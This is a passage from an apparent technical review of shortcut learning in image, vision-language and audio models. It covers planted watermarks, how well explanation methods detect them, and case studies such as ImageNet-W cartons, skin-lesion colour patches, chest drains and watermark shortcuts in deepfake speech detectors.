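The spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. The last column shows how quickly agreement between benchmarks falls as their K values move apart, so a higher number is better. ImageNet-9 fails all three criteria. The animals and plants set fails the third. Bell and colleagues expected this because they had built the set to make the continent hard to recognise.

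They advise developers to calculate K for their own data and choose the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. This gave the best result, or tied for it, on five of the eight datasets tested. The gains were mostly small, and the advice can lead to a worse choice. On one dataset of cat and dog images, following it led to a method with a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, while choosing by the average over all valid benchmarks gave 80.0%.

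### Applying the criteria to planted marks

Most of these benchmarks don't use watermarks. The coloured digits come closest, because the colour was added to the images. The results therefore don't show which methods work best against planted watermarks, but the criteria apply to any test that ranks methods.

An experimenter can use the first criterion to choose how strong to make the mark. In Müller and Berens's digit experiment, for example, methods against shortcuts hardly helped at a correlation of 85%, so a ranking of them at that strength would have been mostly noise. To meet the second criterion, the differences between methods must be large compared with the spread between training runs of the same method.

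K is easy to calculate for a planted mark because the experimenter knows the group of every image. Suppose two classes have 5,000 training images each, every image has a mark, and 95% of the marks in each class match the label. Each class then has 4,750 images with a matching mark and 250 with a mismatched one, so reweighting gives each mismatched image 19 times the weight of a matching one.

The statistic K is unreliable when the mark is never wrong in the training data, because all the images then belong to two groups of equal size and reweighting changes nothing. K will be close to zero even if the network relies entirely on the mark. Comparing K across marks therefore requires some wrong marks in the training data.

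Bassi and colleagues tested eight methods, including ISNet and the ordinary network, on all of the tasks below, so their results allow a rough check of the third criterion. The rank correlation is 1 if the methods rank in the same order on two tests and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Two tests compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Misleading shapes on dogs and misleading shapes on COVID-19 X-rays | 0.81 |
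| Misleading shapes on COVID-19 X-rays and the same task without shapes | 0.90 |
| Misleading shapes on COVID-19 X-rays and tuberculosis X-rays without shapes | 0.45 |

The test sets without shapes came from different hospitals than the training images. The correlation of 0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks because both tests used the same diagnostic task, and probably the same patients. With only eight methods, a correlation of 0.45 could easily arise by chance. AG-Sononet, a network with a built-in attention mechanism, came last in both tests with shapes but third on tuberculosis without them. ISNet came first on tuberculosis both with and without shapes, but the test with shapes was a poor guide to the order of the other methods.

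### Can an explanation reveal the mark?

An explanation method estimates which pixels, concepts or training images influenced a network's output. Adebayo and colleagues tested several such methods on normal networks and on networks that depended on a planted signal. The signals were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

A similarity score measured how closely each heatmap matched an ideal map that highlights only the watermark. The score is near 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. A high score is a correct detection for a network that depends on the watermark, but a false alarm for a normal network shown the same watermarked images.

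| Heatmap method | Bone age, dependent network | Bone age, normal network | Dog breeds, dependent network | Dog breeds, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Every method highlighted the tag when the network depended on it. But the scores for the normal network were often nearly as high, and they were higher for the plain gradient on dog breeds. Someone with only one heatmap could not tell which kind of network had produced it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

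Adebayo and colleagues also tested a concept method, TCAV. The user supplies example pictures of a concept, such as hospital tags, and TCAV measures how strongly a class's output responds when the network's internal activity moves towards that concept. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes with few false alarms, but only when the user tested for them, and it missed the blur even when the user tested for it.

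Participants in their user study rated classifiers from 1 (definitely would not recommend) to 5 (definitely would). These are the median ratings for classifiers that depended on a planted signal.

| What participants saw | Not warned about shortcuts | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people a little more cautious, but only those who received both a warning and TCAV explanations clearly rejected the faulty classifiers. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that these methods reveal a planted signal only some of the time, even when someone is looking for it.

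### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than those measures suggest. They replaced the human judge with a second classifier. For each mark, they trained 100 networks that depended on it and 100 that didn't. They then used explanations from 70 networks of each kind to train the classifier to predict, from a single explanation, whether a network depended on the mark. The score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

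| Images and mark | Heatmaps | Influential training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Flat shapes, noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3D shapes, square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3D shapes, noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

The judge was right every time with the 3D shapes and the square, even on heatmaps of unmarked images from classes unrelated to the mark. People could see no obvious sign of the shortcut in those heatmaps.

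Cardozo and colleagues also found a weakness in the earlier measures. They built an ideal heatmap method that always highlighted what the network used, and a useless one that produced random noise. One of the measures of Adebayo and colleagues compares the heatmaps of a dependent and a normal network on unmarked images. A high similarity means that the heatmaps give no warning of the dependence. The similarity was 0.991 for the ideal method and 0.996 for the random one, so the measure barely distinguished them. The judge's accuracy was 0.82 for the ideal method and 0.51 for the random one.

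The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether a person can find a shortcut in an explanation, while Cardozo and colleagues tested whether the explanation contains any trace of one. The judge also had a large advantage, because it had learned from 70 networks that depended on the same mark it had to detect. A developer looking for an unknown shortcut has no such set of networks. Training the judge on networks that depend on a square and testing it on networks that depend on a stripe would be more convincing.

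The high scores may have another explanation. If the 100 normal networks were trained only on clean images, the judge might have detected whether a network had been trained on marked images rather than whether its answers depended on the mark. To separate these explanations, the experiment would need a third group of networks, trained on images with marks that don't predict the label.

### Salience or information

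Clark and colleagues' 2026 experiment on cats and dogs included such a group, with the watermark on half the pictures of each animal. The AUCs show which networks relied on the watermark.

| Watermark in training | Tested with it mostly on dogs | Tested with it equally on both | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.133 |
| Equally on both | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.847 | 0.871 | −0.024 |

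The heatmaps hardly reflected this difference. Watermarked pixels received about twice the average importance in every group of networks, and the networks trained without watermarks gave them the most. The presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in how much importance that part of the image received, depending on the heatmap method. Only 2% to 3% was explained by whether the watermark had been informative in training or merely common.

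Clark and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps mostly respond to salience, or how strongly something stands out in the picture. A simple edge filter, which uses no network, produced similar maps. They also repeated the experiment with the colour scale inverted, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The networks did just as well, but with most heatmap methods, the watermark now lowered the importance assigned to its area. A method that tracked what the network had learned should not depend on which way the colour scale runs.

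A heatmap can be right to assign some importance to an uninformative mark. The network may use the pixels of a translucent watermark to subtract it from the animal underneath, which is helpful and not a shortcut. The study covers one type of network and the default settings of each heatmap method, so other combinations may do better. It also shows why a bright, sharp mark is a poor test of explanation methods. They will highlight the mark even if the network doesn't rely on it, and this looks like success.

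### Averages over many images

The informative watermark did receive slightly more importance than the uninformative one, and the difference was far too consistent to be chance. Averaging over many images can make such a small effect visible. Hinns and Martens developed a method for this. A segmentation program finds named parts in each picture, such as eyes, mane, hooves and watermark. The method then averages the heatmap within each part:

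average importance of a part = sum of the importance of its pixels / number of its pixels

It takes the absolute value only after averaging, so positive and negative noise within a part cancels out. Finally, it ranks the parts in each picture and averages the ranks over all pictures.

In their horse-or-zebra task, these averages revealed the watermark when about 15% of the zebras were marked, while accuracy revealed it only at 25%. At 25%, the watermark's average rank among the 12 parts was about 2.3, and it approached 1.5 at higher shares. The test pictures were the same for every network, so salience alone can't explain why the watermark rose in the ranking.

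This doesn't show that heatmaps are more sensitive than paired tests, because the accuracy comparison had no adversarial set. The researchers also told the segmentation program to look for a watermark, putting "watermark" in place of "neck" in the list of parts. If they had not suspected the watermark, the table would have had no row for it.

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network trained on images in which only automobiles had a white square in the corner. On clean images, the heatmap's peak still fell in that corner 92% of the time for Grad-CAM, which produces coarse maps from a network's internal features, and 56% of the time for a plain gradient map. The book therefore calls Grad-CAM the more trustworthy detector in such cases. However, Grad-CAM can miss a shortcut when the network was trained on Grad-CAM heatmaps, as in GAIN. Bassi and colleagues explain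 that such training can produce maps that show no attention to the background even though the background still drives the output. GAIN's F1 score fell from 0.935 to 0.100 when the shapes became misleading. Developers should therefore never check a network with the same kind of heatmap they used to train it.

### Judging an explanation by what it can repair

Schnake and colleagues judged explanations by whether they helped to remove a shortcut. Their method, DictXAI, describes each image as a combination of patterns from a fixed dictionary. For handwritten digits, they learned 800 patterns, mostly short strokes. For an image x and patterns dⱼ, the program chooses the amounts αⱼ that minimise

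½ ‖Σⱼ αⱼdⱼ − x‖² + λ Σⱼ |αⱼ|

The first term keeps the combination close to the image, and the second keeps the number of patterns small. The program adds back whatever the patterns miss, so the network's output doesn't change. It then divides the output among the patterns instead of among the pixels.

In one study, researchers stamped every 6 with a stripe, a dotted line or a small signature, and trained networks on the marked digits. They then removed the patterns whose heatmaps overlapped most with the mark, retrained the networks, and measured accuracy on a test set where the mark was not correlated with the digit. With DictXAI, accuracy came within 0.7 percentage points of training on clean images for the stripe, 0.2 for the signature and 0.0 for the dotted line. DictXAI required removing only 1.0% to 5.8% of the patterns, while removing single pixels with LRP required removing 5.7%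 to 9.6% of the pixels. Four other methods did poorly, especially on the stripe and the dotted line.

Accuracy is a better criterion here than the look of a heatmap, because it shows whether the network still relies on the mark. The test measures how cleanly each method separates the mark from the digit. It doesn't show whether DictXAI can find an unknown mark, because the researchers used an exact mask of the mark to choose which patterns to remove. Someone with such a mask could simply have covered that area. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because they come from the removal share that worked best on the test set.

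### When a heatmap and the scores disagree

If a heatmap highlights the mark but the paired scores don't change, or the scores change but the heatmap doesn't highlight the mark, researchers should use the scores to judge whether the network relies on the mark. The scores measure the effect of the mark directly, because the experimenter changes the mark and keeps the content fixed. A heatmap only estimates that effect, and the estimate also depends on the method's formula, the brightness of the pixels and the sharpness of the edges.

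Both kinds of conflict have occurred. Clark and colleagues' uninformative watermarks stood out in the heatmaps but hardly affected the AUC. The heatmaps for Palepu and Beam's CLIP model barely changed, although its scores depended heavily on the letters.

The scores should take priority over a heatmap only if the test could have detected an effect. Before dismissing a heatmap as a false alarm, the experimenter should check that the network can detect the mark, that there are enough test images, and that the clean-trained control behaves as expected. Checking how much the output changes on individual images also helps, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

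Paired scores also cover only the marks that someone thought to plant. If a heatmap highlights another part of the picture, the planted mark test can't show whether the classifier relies on it. The experimenter has to edit that part too, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the copyright tag.

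## What the scores say about shortcuts in real data

Suppose a network scores 40 points lower on the adversarial test set than on the shortcut test set, while the clean-trained control scores the same on both. A reader could draw three conclusions that need different amounts of evidence.

| Claim | What a planted mark test provides | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| This model follows this mark | Direct evidence | Nothing more, for images like those in the test |
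| This way of training is prone to marks of this kind | One example | Other marks, tasks, network designs and training runs |
| A deployed model follows some natural shortcut | A reason to check | A test of that model with that shortcut |

Palepu and Beam's scores show that one CNN relied on five letters on chest X-rays. They are weaker evidence that training on labels generally produces such networks, and no evidence about whether a particular hospital's classifier relies on chest drains. That classifier learned from other images, and a drain looks nothing like a letter, so whether its design readily picks up letters doesn't show whether it relies on drains.

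### Adding marks to a finished model

A hospital that buys a classifier usually can't retrain it, but it can still stamp marks on test images. This is a different experiment, because the finished model has only the associations it learned in training, and the tester may know little about the training images.

If a green triangle has no effect on a trained model, that is almost no evidence that the model resists shortcuts. The triangle probably wasn't correlated with any label in the model's training data, so it wouldn't affect even a model that learned every shortcut available.

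A change in the output is more informative, but it has several possible causes. The mark may resemble a cue the model learned, hide part of the content, or look unlike the training images. If the mark contains a word, a model that can read text may respond to the word's meaning. The tester also can't calculate how much reliance the training data justified, because coverage and consistency are unknown.

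There are three partial substitutes for the clean-trained control:

1. a control mark of the same size and style that doesn't point to a wrong answer,
2. a similar mark that the model is unlikely to have met in training,
3. a second model, retrained after someone has removed the suspected cue from the training images.

### The watermark that means "carton"

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found that many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons had Chinese watermarks in the middle, with the names of carton factories or their contact persons. None of the carton pictures in the validation set had one. A standard ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of the validation cartons, compared with 76% of all validation pictures.

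Li and colleagues then made ImageNet-W by writing the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times across the middle of every validation picture, in white at half opacity. For cartons, this is a shortcut test set. For the other 999 classes, it is an adversarial one. They report two measures:

IN-W Gap = accuracy on all watermarked pictures − accuracy on all ordinary pictures

Carton Gap = accuracy on watermarked cartons − accuracy on ordinary cartons

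| Model | Ordinary accuracy | IN-W Gap | Carton Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 |
| ViT-B/32, a vision transformer | 75.9% | −8.7 | +34 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, zero-shot | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 |
| MAE ViT-H/14, a larger transformer | 86.9% | −3.5 | +30 |
| Average of all models compared | 78.6% | −10.7 | +26.7 |

The gaps are in percentage points. Every model in the comparison lost accuracy overall but gained accuracy on cartons. CLIP was not trained on ImageNet, but Li and colleagues found similar watermarks on carton pictures in LAION, a huge collection of web images that other researchers have used to train CLIP models.

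The Carton Gap is the more specific measure, because few things other than the shortcut would make cartons easier to recognise when there is writing across them. But it is imprecise, because ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so small differences between models mean little. ResNet-50 went from 24 correct cartons to 44, and CLIP's gain of 12 points is only six pictures.

The IN-W Gap combines several effects. ResNet-50 lost 26.7 points of accuracy, but its average probability for "carton" rose by only 7.6 percentage points, so many of its new errors were probably other classes. The writing may have pushed pictures towards classes in which text is common. The watermark also hides part of each picture, but this doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gap. When Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on pictures with random Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters,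 the IN-W Gap shrank from −25.4 to −5.8, although the watermark covered just as much of each test picture.

They tested other watermarks on ResNet-50 as well.

| Watermark | IN-W Gap | Carton Gap |
|---|---|---|
| "Shortcut" three times in Chinese | −26.6 | +40 |
| Numbers from one to six in Chinese | −6.1 | +22 |
| "Shortcut" in Korean | −12.3 | +34 |
| "Shortcut" in Japanese | −2.7 | +18 |
| "Shortcut" in English | −6.4 | +8 |
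| "Shortcut" in Arabic | −7.8 | +4 |

The table only partly supports the conclusion by Li and colleagues that a watermark's presence matters rather than its content. Any writing had some effect, but the size of the effect varied tenfold and was largest for dense Chinese characters like those on the real cartons. Li and colleagues chose that version for ImageNet-W partly because its effect was larger, so the published gaps are closer to a worst case than to an average. Arabic lowered overall accuracy more than Japanese did but barely raised accuracy on cartons, another sign that the two gaps measure different things.

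Still, this is good evidence that trained models follow a natural shortcut. The watermark is visible in the training pictures, heatmaps highlighted it, and adding a copy moved the models towards carton, the one class expected from the training data. A further test would be to train a ResNet-50 without the watermarked cartons. If the models learned the shortcut from those pictures, its Carton Gap should be close to zero.

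### Coloured patches beside skin lesions

In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) retrained their model without the shortcut cue. They used photographs from the ISIC archive, in which the cue, coloured patches (charts for calibrating colours), appears only beside benign lesions. They started from VGG16, an older network pretrained on other images, and trained only its final layers to recognise malignant lesions.

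They then edited the test photographs. They cut patches out of benign photographs and pasted them next to malignant lesions, discarding cases where the patch covered part of the lesion, which left 361 of 492 malignant photographs. They also removed patches from benign photographs by inpainting, in which a program fills a gap with plausible skin. For the second classifier, they inpainted every patch in the training set and trained again.

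| Test photographs | Measure | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, unedited | share recognised as malignant | 0.886 | 0.839 |
| Malignant, patch added | share recognised as malignant | 0.191 | 0.512 |
| Benign with patch, unedited | share recognised as benign | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Benign with patch, patch removed | share recognised as benign | 0.788 | 0.993 |

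The original classifier recognised 320 of the 361 malignant lesions. Adding a patch made it miss 251 of those 320, or 78%. Nauta and colleagues report the loss as 69.5% of the correctly classified lesions, but 69.5% is the share of all 361.

The retrained classifier's score also fell, by 0.327, although its training images contained no patches. Only about half of the original classifier's fall of 0.695 is therefore clearly due to the learned shortcut. The rest isn't explained by the patches hiding skin, because the predictions changed much less when the researchers filled the same areas with inpainted skin. They suggest that the retrained classifier's score fell because the patches were too different from anything in its training data. Subtracting one fall from the other is still only a rough correction, because the original classifier had been trained on images with patches, so their novelty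 wouldn't have lowered its score.

Removing patches gave a cleaner result, because the retrained control classifier's score fell by only 0.006, while the original classifier's fell by 0.211.

The experiment also shows why comparing different photographs with and without a natural cue can mislead. The original classifier recognised 99.9% of benign lesions with a patch but only 53.7% of those without one. That 46-point gap is more than twice the 21 points it lost when the patches were removed from the same photographs. Nauta and colleagues suspect that patches tend to accompany lesions that are more clearly benign. The patches were not assigned at random, but an experimenter can assign planted marks that way, so that marked and unmarked images are equally difficult on average.

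### From pasted labels to real stickers

ImageNet-W and the skin patches each test a copy of a cue that was already in the training data. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) provides the most direct evidence so far on the harder question of whether reliance on an artificial mark predicts errors caused by a real object. It tests vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, with questions of the form "Is there a cat?"

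For each model, they pasted a label naming an absent object onto 100 photographs and asked whether that object was there. As a control, they pasted a label naming an object that really was in the picture and asked about the same absent object. In general form,

reliance = P(wrong answer with misleading edit) − P(wrong answer with control edit)

The control edit cancels much of the effect of simply having a label in the picture. The next test used SCAM, a collection of 1,162 photographs of objects carrying a real sticker or sign with a misleading word, each paired with a copy without the sticker. It measured how much the real stickers increased each model's false "yes" answers.

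The rank correlation between reliance on pasted labels and the effect of the real stickers was 0.76 across 30 models. For nine models not used to design the measure, it was 0.93, with a 95% interval from 0.58 to 1.00. The predictions were fixed before any of the models answered a question about the stickers. Six of the nine share one architecture, so the nine are not independent cases. But a general tendency to answer "yes" doesn't explain the result, since the correlation was still 0.90 after accounting for it.

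This result did not extend to a different text edit, which pasted in a sentence denying that a visible object was there. Reliance on these sentences had a correlation of −0.50 with the effect of the stickers, so models that resisted the denials tended to be misled more by the stickers. Because both edits put misleading text in a picture, an experimenter could easily have chosen the wrong one for predicting the effect of the stickers.

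Reliance on text also did little to predict reliance on scene context, meaning the other objects that suggest something is present. To measure reliance on context, Mohammad and Younis erased an object from a photograph, left the objects that usually appear with it, and asked whether the erased object was there. Across 18 models, the correlation between reliance on denying text and reliance on context was −0.34. The interval, −0.76 to 0.20, is too wide to show whether the two are unrelated or negatively related, but it rules out a strong positive relation. A single text mark therefore can't be used to score a model's general reliance on shortcuts.

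When the models named the object in their own words, reliance measured with yes-or-no questions no longer predicted their order (a correlation of −0.02). Measuring reliance again in that same format gave a correlation of 0.79 on ten models outside the original 30.

A simpler explanation can also account for some apparent successes. Across the nine models, context reliance had a correlation of 0.80 with failure on DASH-B, a set of web images that other researchers had collected because they cause false "yes" answers. But the general tendency to answer "yes" had a correlation of 0.98 with failure, and once Mohammad and Younis accounted for it, reliance added nothing to the prediction.

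### Forecasting errors on new images

If reliance on the right cue carries over, it should help predict how a model will do on new images. Mohammad and Younis use this forecast:

predicted error = source error + reliance × share of misleading cases

The source error is the model's error rate on questions where no cue misleads. With several cues, each adds its own product.

In an invented example, model A has a source error of 5% and a reliance of 0.40, while model B has a source error of 9% and a reliance of 0.10.

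| Share of misleading cases | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 9% |
| 10% | 5 + 4 = 9% | 9 + 1 = 10% |
| 50% | 5 + 20 = 25% | 9 + 5 = 14% |

The forecasts are equal when 5 + 40d = 9 + 10d, where d is the share of misleading cases, so d is about 0.13. Someone who tested only on ordinary images would choose model A, but it is forecast to do worse than the other model when more than about 13% of cases are misleading.

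To estimate that share on new images, Mohammad and Younis used programs that read text or detect missing objects. They calibrated the missing-object detectors on 650 to 1,200 labelled examples. They registered their predictions in advance and tested them on new images from three photo collections. Eighty percent of the questions were about an object that the scene suggested but did not contain. They had to predict which of 21 models would be best.

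| Collection | Average forecast | Average actual error | Model with lowest source error | Model with lowest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImages | 31.1% | 28.3% | 31.5% | 19.9% |
| Objects365 | 27.1% | 25.4% | 29.3% | 17.6% |
| COCO | 35.2% | 7.7% | 6.6% | 6.4% |

The last two columns give the actual error of the chosen model. Using the forecast to choose the model reduced this error from 30.4% to 18.8% on OpenImages and Objects365 together, as predicted. On COCO, the two choices had equal error, contrary to the prediction.

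The successes are less varied than they look, because the forecast switched the choice of model from InternVL3-14B to Qwen2.5-VL-7B on all eight test sets from OpenImages and Objects365. A much simpler rule, always choosing the model with the fewest false "yes" answers on the hardest part of an existing benchmark, would also have picked Qwen2.5-VL-7B. That rule did worse over a wider range of test sets, where the best choice varied.

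The forecast for COCO was more than four times the actual error. About 70% of the misleading questions on COCO's earlier test sets were easy enough for all 21 models to answer correctly, so a cue that pointed the wrong way often did no harm. Counting misleading cases is not enough to predict error if some are much harder than others. On the other two collections, the forecast looks accurate partly because wrong labels raised the measured error. After an audit removed suspect questions from the earlier test sets, the actual error there was about 20%, compared with forecasts of 31% to 32%.

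Reliance ranked the models well by how much the stickers hurt them, but source error on COCO photographs was unrelated to error on SCAM's clean photographs. As a result, the model chosen using the forecast got 16.3% of the sticker questions wrong, compared with 11.5% for the best model. A planted mark can show which models a matching real cue will affect most, but it can't by itself predict their error rates in deployment.

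### Noise, squares and chest drains

Medical researchers have looked inside the network for a different kind of similarity between planted and natural shortcuts. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) trained ResNet-18s on 2,914 CheXpert X-rays to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air in the chest cavity. They planted faint noise over the whole image, a small square in a fixed place, or a small square in a random place.

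The main score is the difference in sensitivity (the share of diseased patients that the network detects) between patients whose image has the mark and those whose image doesn't.

| How often the mark matched the label | Noise | Fixed square | Random square |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marks in training | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 75% | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

Networks trained the ordinary way tended to rely on all three marks, most of all on noise. Results like these support a claim about the training method, particularly since Boland and colleagues also found large differences on skin lesions. Noise also affects a network that never learned it (0.13 in the first row).

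To see where in the network each mark took effect, the researchers attached a probe to each of many intermediate layers. A probe is a small linear classifier that tries to predict the disease from that layer's activity. Its confidence is how far its output probability is from 0.5. In networks trained with a perfectly predictive mark, noise made the probes overconfident in the earliest layers, compared with a clean-trained network. Squares made them overconfident mainly in later layers. This makes sense because early layers respond to fine texture and later ones to shapes.

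Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same pattern with natural cues in MedCLIP, a model that other researchers had trained on X-rays and reports. They attached 17 probes to its image network, a ResNet-50, without changing the network. They expected chest drains, which are compact objects, to behave like squares, and differences between X-ray scanners to behave like noise.

On NIH X-rays, the network's confidence stayed low through the first 13 blocks and then rose, as it had with the squares. In a Spanish collection, confidence about pneumothorax rose early in a comparison of two makes of scanner. These results suggest that the planted shortcuts of Boland and colleagues behave similarly to real ones.

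The scores are weak evidence of shortcuts in real data. In the network's later layers, confidence rose for patients with pneumothorax whether or not they had a drain, so the probes may have been responding to the collapsed lung. In the Spanish collection, one scanner had only four positive test images, and its images also carried an "R" in the corner, which is a compact cue rather than a diffuse one. The curves for enlarged hearts showed no sign of a scanner shortcut. Boland and colleagues could compare each network with a counterpart trained on clean data, but MedCLIP has no counterpart trained on images without drains.

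Depth is also hard to interpret, because a confidence curve can't separate two processes. According to *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025), shallow layers mostly contribute by encoding the shortcut feature and deep layers mostly by losing the core feature.

The scores also leave it unclear whether the model relies on drains. The final probe had an AUC of 0.840 for X-rays with drains and 0.812 for those without. This gap of 0.028 doesn't measure reliance on drains if each AUC compares patients within one group. All the patients in the first group have drains and none in the second do, so the presence of a drain can't help the model tell the sick from the healthy in either group. A model that used only drains would score 0.5 in both groups and show no gap.

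A better test would compare patients across the two groups. If the drain helps the model, the model should do well on pairs in which only the patient with pneumothorax has a drain, and badly on pairs in which only the patient without pneumothorax has one. Pedersen and colleagues give the number of images of each kind, so we can work out which results on these pairs are consistent with their scores.

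| Pair | Share of all pairs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Both have a drain | 29% | 0.840 |
| Neither has a drain | 20% | 0.812 |
| Only the patient with pneumothorax has a drain | 34% | unknown |
| Only the patient without pneumothorax has a drain | 17% | unknown |
| All pairs | 100% | 0.839 |

For the total to be 0.839, the two unknown scores must average about 0.849, weighted by their shares. The published scores are compatible with both unknown scores being 0.849, which would mean no reliance on drains, or with their being 1.00 and 0.54, which would mean strong reliance.

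Errors in the drain labels add to the uncertainty. People labelled the drains on X-rays with pneumothorax, but a network labelled those on the other X-rays. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images and found drains in three that were labelled "no drain". Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but mistakes in the network's labels matter a lot because patients with a drain and no pneumothorax are the natural counterexamples to the shortcut.

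A simple screening test also needs those patients. *UNMASK* first compares texts with and without a misleading cue, and drops cues that make no significant difference before creating edited examples. For the drains, this would mean checking whether MedCLIP reports pneumothorax more often in unaffected patients with a drain than in those without. This screening is impossible for the skin patches because no malignant photograph had a patch, so only editing can supply the counterexamples.

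### When real watermarks became a shortcut

Watermarks have become a natural shortcut in commercial synthetic speech. Some companies that sell artificial voices now add an inaudible watermark to everything their programs generate, so that others can identify the audio later. Developers train deepfake detectors on such recordings. If only the fake speech has a watermark, a detector can learn to detect the watermark.

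*The Watermark Shortcut* first reproduced this in a controlled experiment with two detectors trained on the same collection of real and fake speech. For one detector, every fake training clip carried PerTh, a watermark from Resemble AI. The other, the clean-trained control, had no added watermarks in its training clips. The paper reports the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of real clips it wrongly flags. Guessing gives 50%, and lower is better.

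| Test clips with a watermark | Clean-trained detector | Watermark-trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes only (shortcut) | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| None (clean) | 13.8% | 31.2% |
| Real speech only (adversarial) | 16.4% | 74.6% |
| All clips | 12.9% | 17.4% |

The detector trained with watermarks scores almost perfectly on test clips that resemble its training clips, but far worse than guessing when the association between watermark and label is reversed. At its normal threshold, it flagged 58% of watermarked real recordings as fake, while the control flagged 0.3%. It was also about nine percentage points worse than the control on two other collections of unmarked speech. Two other detector designs showed the same pattern, which supports the broader claim about this way of training.

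The researchers then tested a commercial detector that they could only query online. They added watermarks to 100 real English recordings.

| Watermark | Real recordings flagged as fake | Average "fakeness" score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 7.8% |
| WavMark | 0 | 4.3% |
| AudioSeal | 7 | 13.0% |
| SilentCipher | 10 | 13.1% |
| PerTh | 13 | 19.3% |

WavMark is a similar watermark that was probably absent from the model's training data, and adding it didn't raise the score. The vendor confirmed that the training data contained a lot of speech with PerTh. Together with the change in output when PerTh was added, this is strong evidence that a deployed model follows a natural shortcut. The numbers are small, though. The model flagged nine more recordings with PerTh and only three more with AudioSeal, which could be chance.

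The laboratory detector still predicted the commercial one's behavior poorly. Removing the watermark from fake speech made the laboratory detector miss 80% of the fakes, compared with 37% for the control, but the commercial detector caught nearly all fakes with or without a watermark. The researchers attribute this to its larger and more varied training data, from which it had also learned real signs of synthesis. The planted mark experiment correctly predicted that the shortcut would exist and would harm innocent speakers, but it greatly overestimated the harm and wrongly predicted that forgers could evade detection by removing the watermark.

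For the laboratory detector, the researchers also found a simple fix. They trained it on two copies of the collection, one without watermarks and one with a watermark on every clip, real or fake, so the watermark carried no information about the label. The equal error rate on unmarked clips fell from 31.2% to 14.4%, close to the control's 13.8%, and adding a watermark to real speech changed the share of false alarms by less than one percentage point. The fix relies on being able to add the watermark to any clip. It would be harder to apply to chest drains, because researchers can't put one in a healthy patient, and editing one convincingly into an image takes much more work than adding a watermark.

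### Shortcuts that planted marks leave out

A stamped mark is easy to test because it is separate from the content, but many natural shortcuts are not. Boland and colleagues came closer to this case with computer-generated brain scans, in which subtle changes in the shape of the brain went with the disease label 65% of the time. A network trained on these scans had a larger difference in sensitivity than one trained on scans without the added changes. They could make this comparison only because the program that generated the scans could leave the changes out. For a real patient, no scan exists of the same brain with a different shape. The method of Nauta and colleagues has the same limit, since it requires a cue that someone can identify and cut out of the picture.

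Real images also contain several shortcuts at once. To study this, Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a dataset with two classes, city cars and country cars. In training, 95% of the cars had a matching background and 95% had a matching object beside them, such as a stop sign or a cow. An ordinary network's accuracy was 97.6% on images with the same mix as in training. It was 15.3 points lower when only the background was unusual and 11.2 points lower when only the object was. When both were unusual, it was 69.2 points lower, far more than the two separate drops combined. Testing one cue at a time would have missed most of the problem, because the other cue still pointed to the right answer.

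Reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut can also increase its reliance on another. GroupDRO is a training method that concentrates on the groups where the network does worst. When it had labels for the backgrounds, it reduced the drop in accuracy from unusual backgrounds from 14.6 to 4.2 points, but the drop from unusual objects grew from 11.3 to 26.9 points. A developer who had planted only a background cue would have seen the improvement and missed the increased reliance on objects.

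Other cues are partly legitimate, while the ideal planted mark is worthless outside the experiment. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a study of programs that choose the best algorithm for a problem, gives a formula that makes the difference clear. Let h be a model's prediction, y the correct value, and h̄ the prediction averaged over all values of the shortcut feature while the core feature stays fixed. If the shortcut feature adds no information about y in use, then

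E[(h − y)²] = E[(h̄ − y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²]

The left side is the average squared error. The last term is the part of that error that comes from reacting to the shortcut. It can't be negative, so removing the reaction can't increase the error. But the study's unstable features also carried some information that remained valid, and the argument doesn't hold for that information. Removing all reliance on such a feature could therefore make predictions worse.

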